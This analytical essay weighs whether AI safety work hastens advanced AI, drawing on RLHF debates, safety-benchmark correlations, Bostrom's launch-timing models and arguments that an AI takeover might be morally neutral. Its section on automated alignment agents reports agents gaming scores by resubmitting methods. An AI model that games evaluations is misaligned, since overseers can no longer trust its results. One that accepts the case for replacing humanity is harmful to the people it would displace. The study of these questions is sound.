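Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's ratings to train one model to predict which answers they prefer, then trains the main model to give answers that the first model scores highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 because he hoped it would help with alignment, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

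Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended that work, arguing that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen where it fails. More ambitious methods also need the same ingredients. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, so they still have to learn from human judgements, which are expensive to collect.

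He thought the commercial side effects were small because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as human feedback, which companies would have adopted themselves once it became valuable. He compared avoiding work on human feedback to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. He guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

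A critic commenting under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* thought the effect was much larger. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, and the critic credited most of that success to RLHF. The critic estimated that ChatGPT added about $10 billion to investment in AI, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent on that broad definition of investment. He estimated that advanced AI would have come one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because they expected much of the new money to go directly to building human-level AI.

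If an extra year before advanced AI raises p by one percentage point, losing a week lowers p by about 0.02 points and losing 16 weeks lowers it by about 0.3. The larger loss would cancel the work of about 100 people like the safety worker in the earlier example, who each add 0.003 points over ten years. But these figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and Christiano attributed its success mainly to a convenient chat interface and a much better underlying model.

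The evidence on what RLHF contributed is mixed. OpenAI trained its model text-davinci-002 on answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better, and the two may also have had different training data. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which they considered commercially unviable because it behaved so badly in early 2023. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, but that was only a guess. Another commenter blamed poor training, since other models without RLHF did not have the same faults.

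Safety training has since become an ordinary part of the product. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that models now refuse more than 97 per cent of harmful requests, compared with almost none at first, and that such successes have increased the use of AI worldwide. This supports the critic's view that alignment techniques attract users, but it does not show how much sooner advanced AI will arrive, or that companies would not have developed the techniques on their own.

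In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture replied to Christiano that few researchers worked at the frontier before ChatGPT and that they faced little market pressure, so an idea that seems obvious to one person may not occur to anyone else for some time. Conjecture also argued that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher excused causing one because someone else would soon do it anyway. It wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone advanced capabilities for the sake of alignment, because money and prestige encourage people to find arguments for doing so. A commenter who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind felt mostly the opposite pressure, from a community that disapproves of capabilities work.

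Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. The chance that others would have done the same work doesn't change whether the benefits outweigh the harm if it reduces both in the same proportion.

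The harm from speeding up AI also depends on which period is shortened. If ChatGPT came out a week early and later progress kept the same pace, the lost week came from the years before its release, when few people were working to reduce the risks of AI. Christiano therefore considered the loss small, and the figure of one point a year probably overstates it. His argument is weaker if ChatGPT also started a race between Google and Microsoft, as the critic believed, because a race would leave less time after the release too.

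### When a model looks safe enough

A company's managers would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, but they don't bear the loss of all the people who would have lived later. They may therefore accept more risk than is good for society. Safety research can lower the risk enough for them to accept it while it is still too high for everyone else.

Suppose that the risk of launching an advanced system starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, as in the timing model of the last section, and that the company will launch when it reaches 5 per cent. That takes about 14 years. A breakthrough that immediately halves the risk lets the company launch after seven years, but the risk at launch is still 5 per cent because the company has used the whole improvement to launch sooner. If it had kept to the original date, the risk would have been 2.5 per cent. With a background hazard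 of 0.1 per cent a year, the earlier launch raises the chance of a good outcome by about 0.65 percentage points, whereas keeping to the original date would have raised it by about 2.5. In the same model, society would do best to wait until the risk was about 1 per cent.

Safety work does harm in this example if it halves only the apparent risk. The company again launches after seven years, believing the risk is 5 per cent when it is actually 10. The chance of a good outcome is then more than four percentage points lower than if nobody had done the work.

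Some people say RLHF hides problems in this way, since it teaches a model to avoid whatever looks bad to the people judging it. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that if companies didn't have it, they would use cruder fixes for the same faults.

None of this applies if competition, rather than safety concerns, determines when a company launches. The company then launches on the same date with or without a safety breakthrough, so a breakthrough that halves the risk has its full effect. Both competition and safety concerns seem to influence when companies launch. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in 2026 while they improved their security, so faster progress on security would probably have ended those pauses sooner.

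Showing that a system is safe enough is harder than showing that it is capable, because it requires evidence that the system won't do something even when people try to make it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes that when a model passes 99.9 per cent of a test, the 0.1 per cent it fails is more informative than the rest.

### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety tests measure anything that greater capability would not improve by itself. They combined the results of 12 capabilities tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models, using the direction in which the models' results varied most. They then calculated the correlation between the models' rankings on each safety test and their rankings on this score. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means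 they are reversed.

| Safety test | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
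| Human jailbreaks | resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Capabilities tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first four safety tests in the table correlated with capability at least as strongly as a typical capabilities test did. Around half of all the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such capability improvements as progress on safety.

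The study shows that more capable models do better on these tests, but not that work on the tests speeds up AI. It still casts doubt on how much some safety work achieves. If larger models will avoid misconceptions anyway, someone who fixes the problem today has only made the improvement happen sooner. Ren and colleagues recommend working on faults that will persist or get worse as models grow.

The choice of measure can help separate progress in safety from progress in capabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, also rewards accuracy. On one test of knowledge, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for the part of the score that measures only errors in confidence. A researcher who tries to improve that part is less likely to just make the model more capable.

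Later studies mostly find that more capable models are not automatically safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested models' tendency to use dangerous capabilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the most capable models often had lower safety scores on hazardous biology. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews research on AI agents and reports that safety training made them less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have.

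*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on two knowledge tests tended to do better at practical tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge scores had almost no correlation with resisting jailbreaks (0.08). With about 40 models, the correlation became −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks, though these changes could be due to chance. Two of the safety tests seemed to trade off against each other among seven models (−0.64), but not among 18. Ren and colleagues used only 26 chat models, so their exact figures are also somewhat uncertain.

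These results are fairly good news for safety work, because they suggest that more capable models won't make it redundant. But they also show how easily a developer could mistake an unsafe model for a safe one. On a test of whether models can recognise dangerous behaviour, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 models. Another test counted failed attempts at harmful tasks as safe, so a model could score better by being incompetent.

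### AI systems that do alignment research

AI systems can now do some safety research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and shared the result before trying again. Their best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

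Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems for which people proposed ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

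The methods probably did little for capabilities. The rules disqualified any method that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and nobody asked the agents to make models better at these things. But if someone replaced the safety tests with capabilities tests, the same agents could use the same procedure to search for ways to make models more capable. Sharing results seemed to help the agents, since in a single trial without sharing, their score on sycophancy fell from 23 to 17 per cent of the possible improvement. Sharing would presumably help agents working on capabilities too.

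AI companies already use agents heavily in research, so publishing this procedure may not speed them up much. Chen and colleagues worry that automating research will favour capabilities work over safety work in any case. Some alignment failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so testing for them is slow, whereas feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

Automated alignment could also shorten the time between training a model and releasing it. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of the usual alignment training. The improved model scored 65 per cent on a test of the ten problems, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The training used about 2,400 examples, while published methods have used hundreds of thousands. Whether this makes AI safer depends partly on whether companies use the time they save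 to look for faults that no test covers yet.

Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. The cheating didn't affect the methods the researchers reported, but an agent that optimized harder for high scores could make a model look safer than it is.

The agents' choices are also relevant to the dispute about RLHF. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model to imitate its own better answers. For jailbreaks, they switched from imitation to learning from preferences once the latter worked better. So Christiano seems to be right that imitation is a good substitute for RLHF for some purposes, but not for all.

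### Two numbers for each project

Since a project can both reduce risk and hasten AI, calling it safety work or capabilities work doesn't settle whether it does good. Two numbers describe it better. Let a be its direct effect on the probability of a good outcome, and b the number of years by which it brings advanced AI forward. If an extra year of preparation is worth p′, the net change in probability is

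a − p′ × b

The value of reaching the good future sooner is tiny on a long horizon, so the formula leaves it out.

Suppose a project adds 0.003 percentage points directly, as the safety worker did, but brings AI forward by one day. If a year is worth one point, a day is worth 1/365, or about 0.0027 points. The project's net benefit is about 0.0003 points, a tenth of its direct benefit. The table shows how this depends on the value of a year.

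| Value of an extra year | Net effect if AI comes one day sooner | Largest acceleration at which the project still does good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | +0.0027 points | 11 days |
| 0.28 points (the doubling model) | +0.0022 points | 4 days |
| 1 point | +0.0003 points | 26 hours |
| 5 points | −0.0107 points | 5 hours |

Speeding up AI by a day is a lot for one person, since the capabilities worker sped it up by only nine hours in ten years. One participant in a forum debate guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1 per cent. Over ten years that comes to at most 36 days, or under an hour for each of 1,000 safety workers. If getting there a year sooner is worth one percentage point in the chance of a good future, the side effect would cancel only about 3 per cent of what each of them adds.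 On this estimate, premise 3 holds for the average safety worker, and the danger comes from a few unusually influential projects such as RLHF.

The estimate is only a guess, and so is any estimate of the direct effect. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. But it is often possible to tell which projects have larger side effects. Making models more reliable removes a major obstacle to selling them. Research on predicting new capabilities could also help people develop them, and one respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025) worried that this could offset the research's benefits. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, seems safer so far. A participant in the same forum debate couldn't name a leading model that owed its accuracy to interpretability, although others expected such work to inspire better designs.

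A project that advances both safety and capabilities may not be beneficial overall, even if it advances safety more, because a unit of progress in one field may be worth much more or less than a unit in the other. People often defend such projects by appealing to differential technological development, arguing that the projects help safety more than capabilities.

Suppose a project advances safety as much as two years of an average safety worker's research, and capabilities as much as one year of an average capabilities worker's. In the earlier example, a year of safety work added 0.0003 points, and a year of capabilities work brought AI forward by 0.0001 years. The project therefore adds 0.0006 points directly, and does good overall only if an extra year before AI arrives is worth less than six points. Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two just before AI becomes dangerous implied a value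 of 5 to 10 points a year, so at such a time the project could do harm. The two-to-one ratio is even less reassuring if safety research is short of time rather than workers.

Choosing the project with the best ratio can also lead to too much caution. A project that adds 0.0001 points and doesn't speed up AI at all has an infinitely good ratio. Another project adds 0.003 points but brings AI forward by an hour. If a year is worth one point, that hour subtracts about 0.0001 points, so the second project still does 29 times as much good as the first. The researcher should not turn down the job detecting deception just because her tests might make agents more useful. She should ask how much sooner companies would give those agents more freedom, and whether the tests would catch the deception that matters.

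## If only people alive today count

The comparison of the two jobs has so far relied mostly on the impersonal view, which gives possible future people full weight. On a person-affecting view, all that matters is the good of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. One source of its appeal, the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out, is that no existing person is worse off if we decline to create someone who would have had a good life and nothing else changes. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, but the loss of all later generations does not make it worse.

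Bostrom discussed this view at the end of his 2003 paper. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from the average person alive, which he thought comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. By that measure, reducing existential risk is very important but does not override everything else. However, he also thought it overconfident to put the chance that technology will halt ageing within our lifetimes below about 1 per cent. If ageing might be halted, people alive today have an enormous amount to gain, and they could miss out by dying in a catastrophe or of old age first. Bostrom concluded that someone with a person-affecting view therefore has to balance speed against safety.

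### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom tried to work out that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, whereas other writers had compared it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced coronary disease has only a small chance of dying on any given day, but the risk accumulates. Surgery might kill him at once, but if it succeeds, he gains many years of better health. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. He expects that a well-aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

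His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age. With it, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or

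x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The table shows how this threshold changes if superintelligence extends life less, or also makes each year better.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Years as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom has warned that it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable on this basis. The figure is only the highest risk at which launching still raises life expectancy, in a model that ignores how the risk is shared and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their fiftieth. One critic pointed out that the calculation gives the same result if the launch is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each, which most people would find horrific. Bostrom's reply appealed to two values that average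 life expectancy leaves out: killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and some people object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also sets aside the impersonal view and what Bostrom calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation and the moral status of digital minds. In the forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it might form part of a more plausible view. He says in the paper that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the decision to leave the impersonal view for later "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless advice readers will take from his results. Bostrom conceded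 to another critic that people might well quote the paper loosely.

### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom's next models ask when to launch. As in the earlier timing model, safety research lowers the risk of the launch by a fixed proportion each year, but the background hazard is now ordinary death instead of extinction. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, m₁ the chance after it, and r the rate at which the launch risk falls. Waiting stops being worthwhile once that risk has fallen to

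x = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. In the earlier model, which used a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the best time was when the risk had fallen to about 1 per cent.

The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times for safety progress of 10 per cent a year. Each row after the first adds an assumption to the row above.

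| Assumption | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for 3% less per year | no wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | no wait | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | no wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

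Discounting later years favours delaying superintelligence, because the centuries it might add to people's lives lose most of their value, while the next few decades lose little. If life would be better after the launch, that favours launching sooner. If it would be much better, discounting also favours launching sooner, because the improvement is worth less the later it comes.

The last row allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails. Bostrom represents this by valuing x years of life as x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with γ = 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Twice as many years are worth only 1.67 times as much, so someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip. But a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, so the threshold in the choice between now and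 never falls only from 97 to 93 per cent. Estimates based on ordinary lifespans may be a poor guide to how people value a thousand extra years.

In these models, people who expect safety research to make little progress have the most reason to hurry, unless the initial risk is extremely high. In Bostrom's first model, if safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, even at a 50 per cent risk. If safety improves by 50 per cent a year, the best choice is to wait 3.9 years, by which time the risk is about 3 per cent.

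Binder likewise warned in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival have reason to take bigger risks than would be best for humanity. If a company uses a safety breakthrough to launch sooner, as in the last section, the loss is smaller on a person-affecting view, because an earlier successful launch also saves lives.

### Hurry first, pause later

Safety research may go faster once a system capable of superintelligence exists but nobody has yet deployed it. Researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom assumes the risk would fall at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 per cent for five years, and more slowly after that. In one scenario, such a system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until it arrives. If the risk starts at 20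 per cent, the best pause before deployment is about nine months.

If the decision-maker could also shorten the five years, the best plan would be to skip them and then pause for 1.3 years. The same plan is best if the risk starts at 50 per cent. At 80 per cent, the best plan is to keep the full five years and then pause for 2.2 years. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for the general pattern of hurrying at first and slowing down later.

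In another version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, and the system's chance of failing each test equals the risk at that moment. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In a scenario where the system already exists, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because good results allow an early launch. The researcher's safety job could produce tests like these. They would be useful even if they made no system safer, provided companies were willing to act on bad results.

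Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. If it exempts national security, work may move to the military. He finds it more attractive for a leading company to use its own lead to pause, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends when a rival catches up. But the leaders are only a few months apart, so such a pause would be shorter than most of those he recommends.

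### A head count

A simpler comparison is to count lives. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. If a successful launch would save everyone alive at the time, a year's delay means up to 62 million more deaths. The world has a little over eight billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk by 62/80, or about 0.8, percentage points. But the people who die during the delay would have been saved only if the launch went well, so with p = 0.8 the break-even reduction is closer to 0.6 points.

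On the impersonal view, with a horizon of a million years, an extra year needed to add only 0.00008 percentage points to be worthwhile. Counting only people alive today raises that threshold by a factor of almost 8,000. This has the same effect as setting T in the break-even formula to about 130 years, the time 62 million deaths a year would take to reach eight billion.

In the doubling model, an extra year of safety research added 0.28 points. On the head count, that is too little to justify a delay, and capabilities work still saves some lives on net after subtracting those lost by cutting safety research short. If an extra year added one point, capabilities work would lose more lives than it saved. Amodei's hopes for the period just before AI becomes dangerous imply 5 to 10 points a year, many times the gain needed to justify a delay. So someone who cares only about people alive today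 could consistently favour speed now and caution later.

For the researcher with two job offers, the capabilities job brings AI forward by about nine hours. That saves 62,000 lives if the launch is certain to succeed, or about 50,000 in expectation if p = 0.8. The safety job lowers the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, which saves about 230,000 lives, roughly four or five times as many. It would lose this advantage if its effect were five times smaller, whereas on the impersonal view its effect would have to be about 36,000 times smaller.

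A factor of five is well within the uncertainty of these estimates. If someone else would do 90 per cent of her work in the safety job but only half of it in the capabilities job, the two jobs are about equal. Other corrections favour safety. If a shortage of computing power reduces the nine hours to between two and four, the safety job leads by between 12 and 23 to one. Subtracting the safety research that an earlier arrival would cut short, at 0.28 points a year, raises the original lead to about eight to one.

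Bostrom's timing models assume too high a death rate. A yearly rate of 2.5 per cent would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. A population with 40 years left on average doesn't lose a fortieth of its members every year, since most people die late in life. With the actual rate of just under 0.8 per cent and an initial risk of 20 per cent, Bostrom's first model gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months, and a launch at a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 19. The true wait would be slightly shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

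The table applies the head count to Bostrom's five-year scenario, starting from a 20 per cent risk and eight billion people.

| Plan | Launch | Risk at launch | People saved, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry, no pause | now | 20% | 6.4 billion |
| No hurry, no pause | in 5 years | 15% | 6.5 billion |
| No hurry, nine-month pause | in 5.8 years | 9% | 6.9 billion |
| Hurry, 1.3-year pause | in 1.3 years | 10% | 7.1 billion |

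Hurrying saves more people if the company then pauses, but leads to about 100 million more deaths if it doesn't. The pause makes the larger difference in either case. A capabilities worker can help her company hurry, but she usually has little control over whether it pauses afterwards, especially if rivals are close behind. The case for her work is also weaker if safety researchers need those five years to prepare, since Bostrom assumes that the rapid progress at the end would be just as fast without those years.

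### Old and young

Averages hide large conflicts of interest between people with different risks of dying. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, the formula implies that the best time to launch for someone with a 5 per cent yearly chance of dying is when the launch's risk has fallen to about 32 per cent. For someone with a 0.3 per cent chance, it is when the risk has fallen to about 2 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a death rate as low as the model's post-launch rate, so she should want to wait at least until her own risk of dying begins to rise.

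Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and many of them cannot wait for better odds. He also considers the opposite view, that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. That view would give more weight to the interests of the young and justify a much longer wait.

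Bostrom rejects that view because old age today often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that more life can be valuable to people past 70, but it doesn't settle how much risk they may impose on the young for treatments that nobody has yet developed. The young could lose decades they would almost certainly have had.

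### Consent and concern for the future

People can't opt out of a risk of extinction the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed by AI they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to assume that they are confused about what they want and then launch superintelligence on their behalf.

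When a forum commenter made a similar point about the patient's wishes, Bostrom responded that the actual decision will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. He thought it may be more useful to ask how people can influence the outcome at the margin. The researcher is also acting at the margin, since her choice does not decide whether anyone launches. But the safety job reduces a risk that most people have not agreed to, while the capabilities job brings it closer. People who die during a delay may not have agreed to the delay either, though extinction, unlike a delay, would prevent a later vote.

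Many people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom considers that some grandparents would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but argues that younger people's concern for their parents roughly cancels this out. Häggström objects that this counts only people alive today, while he also cares about future generations. In a later exchange, Bostrom pointed out that voters and governments spend far more on their own citizens than on the distant future. Another participant answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

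Even moderate concern for the future changes the results a great deal. One commenter suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. In Bostrom's first model, with an initial risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, they could then wait about 11 years to launch instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 6 per cent. In the head count, someone who thinks losing all future generations is only as bad as losing everyone now alive should double the value of preventing extinction, which increases the safety job's lead to about nine to one.

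### Whether AI would end ageing soon

The figure of 62 million lives a year depends on superintelligence saving everyone who would otherwise die. Some people will still die in accidents, and treatments may not reach everyone. If superintelligence saved only a quarter of those 62 million people, a year's delay would break even at about 0.2 points instead of 0.8.

Superintelligence might also extend life without ending ageing. Suppose it gave everyone 20 extra years, as in the less optimistic case of Bostrom's simplest model. The 62 million people who die during a year's delay would lose 1.2 billion years of life in total. A percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent, in expectation, to 80 million people losing 60 years each, or 4.8 billion years. A year's delay would therefore break even if it reduced extinction risk by about 0.26 percentage points, and the safety job's expected benefit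 would be about 14 times that of the capabilities job.

A delay between the arrival of superintelligence and the first treatments does not by itself reduce the benefit of getting superintelligence sooner. If treatments always came ten years after superintelligence, bringing it forward by a year would still bring them forward by a year. The benefit shrinks only if something else determines when treatments arrive, such as a shortage of hospitals or factories. Bostrom expects clinical trials and the time needed to reach patients everywhere to slow the medical benefits of AI systems just short of superintelligence.

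Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, humanity could wait 50 years for safer AI at about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today. Critics objected that he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and that he ignores the possibility of preserving people's brains until medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but noted that anti-ageing research has been slow and that hardly anyone chooses preservation.

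## Whether the long future can carry the argument

In the earlier example, where a good future lasts a million years, the safety job does about 36,000 times as much good as the capabilities job if future people count fully. This figure depends on three assumptions: a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the safety worker's effect lasts as long as the future does, and humanity will survive for a very long time if it gets through the arrival of AI. Some critics reject these assumptions without rejecting the impersonal view.

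### If AI replaced humanity

If a large asteroid killed everyone, Earth might never have a civilisation again. If an AI system killed everyone, the AI would still be there. Barnett, who opposes slowing AI down, argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that this difference undermines the usual case for alignment. His argument has four premises:

1. An AI capable of displacing humanity would go on to build a civilisation of its own, which could spread through space.
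2. What matters is the total wellbeing of all conscious beings, or how far their preferences are satisfied, whatever their species. This is the view of total utilitarians.
3. AI systems that do not share human preferences would probably still be conscious.
4. Their civilisation would be about as likely as a human one to contain vast numbers of good lives.

If all four are true, total utilitarians should regard alignment research as roughly neutral. Barnett still thinks it is worthwhile because it protects people alive now.

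For the third premise, Barnett points out that octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, even though their last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved more than once, it is probably not rare. Most theories also explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that computers could perform. Odd goals don't rule out consciousness, since an AI might get real satisfaction from making paperclips, as a person can from a luxury watch.

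For the fourth, Barnett argues that AI trained largely on human writing would probably absorb human ideas about what is valuable. Human control is also a low standard to compare against, because few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious beings to use them, for example by raising animals for meat.

Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, was less optimistic. He thought it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some strange version of profit. A critic on the forum objected that most of the value in the future will probably come from deliberate attempts to create it. If a tenth of people wanted to do as much good as possible with computing power, while the rest competed for status by buying land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, the altruists could buy most of the computing power cheaply.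 Some humans have such aims, but we don't know whether an AI that seized power would. The critic also guessed that two civilisations trying to create good experiences could differ a hundredfold in how much good they got from the same computer.

Defenders of the replacement argument answer that happiness pursued selfishly counts as much as happiness created out of altruism, so a civilisation of contented, selfish AIs could be very valuable. They add that an AI-led future might have far more inhabitants than a human-led one, which might have a small population with high incomes. The possibility that AI is not conscious is also a weaker reason to prefer a human-led future than it seems, because that future would probably contain a great many AI systems too. Barnett expects economic efficiency to determine whether those systems are conscious, just as it would if AI were in charge.

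The break-even formula shows how good the AI civilisation would have to be to change the choice between the two jobs. Let c be its expected value as a fraction of the value of a good human-led future. Raising the probability of the good outcome by Δp then gains only (1 − c) × Δp × T. Arriving sooner gains slightly more than before, because the AI civilisation would start sooner too. The two jobs do equal good when

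Δp = (p + (1 − p)c) / (1 − c) × δt / T

The table uses the figures from the earlier example, with p = 0.8.

| Value of the AI civilisation (c) | Break-even horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28 years |
| 50% | 62 years |
| 90% | 340 years |
| 99% | 3,500 years |
| 99.99% | 350,000 years |

With a horizon of a million years, the capabilities job does more good only if c is above about 99.997 per cent. Someone who knows nothing about the values of future AI might put c near 100 per cent, but ignorance alone doesn't justify such precision. If c is above 100 per cent, safety work does harm on this view.

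Another reason to expect a lower c is that people who remain in control can still decide later to create AI successors and choose their values carefully, which they couldn't do after a takeover. So even someone who would be happy for AI to inherit the universe should prefer to choose which AI does, and that takes a good deal of alignment research. The replacement argument favours capabilities work only if the AI that would otherwise take over is almost exactly as good as the alternative, or better. If it is worse than that, the argument just reduces the safety worker's lead.

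Some people reject the second premise. They care about the survival of human civilisation and the things humans value, and do not regard this as a prejudice. One defender of the replacement argument compared a takeover to the turnover of generations, in which everyone alive dies and others take their place. A critic answered that children share their parents' genes and culture, which gives us much better reason to expect them to care about similar things. For someone who rejects the premise, the loss from a takeover could be nearly total even if the AI civilisation were happy.

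If an asteroid killed all humans, another civilisation might eventually take our place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation at more than 50 per cent, provided that most other mammals survived. If no species did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction is worth about 75 per cent less than it seems, but this raises the break-even horizon only from 28 years to about 110.

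### Whether effects on values fade

An AI civilisation with worse values would be an astronomical loss only if it kept those values. Defenders of the replacement argument doubt that it would. They argue that safety research, unlike preventing an asteroid strike, mostly affects the values of whoever runs civilisation rather than whether civilisation exists at all. Values have changed constantly throughout history, so this influence may fade. That would leave only the short-term effects to compare. Safety research would make AI kinder to people in the near future, while faster AI progress would bring them better medicine and more wealth sooner.

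The influence would have to fade quickly to reverse the choice between the jobs. If it lasts for 1,000 years and then disappears, T for the safety worker is 1,000 years, and her job still does about 36 times as much good as the capabilities job. If the AI civilisation is also 90 per cent as good as the human one during that time, her job does about three times as much good.

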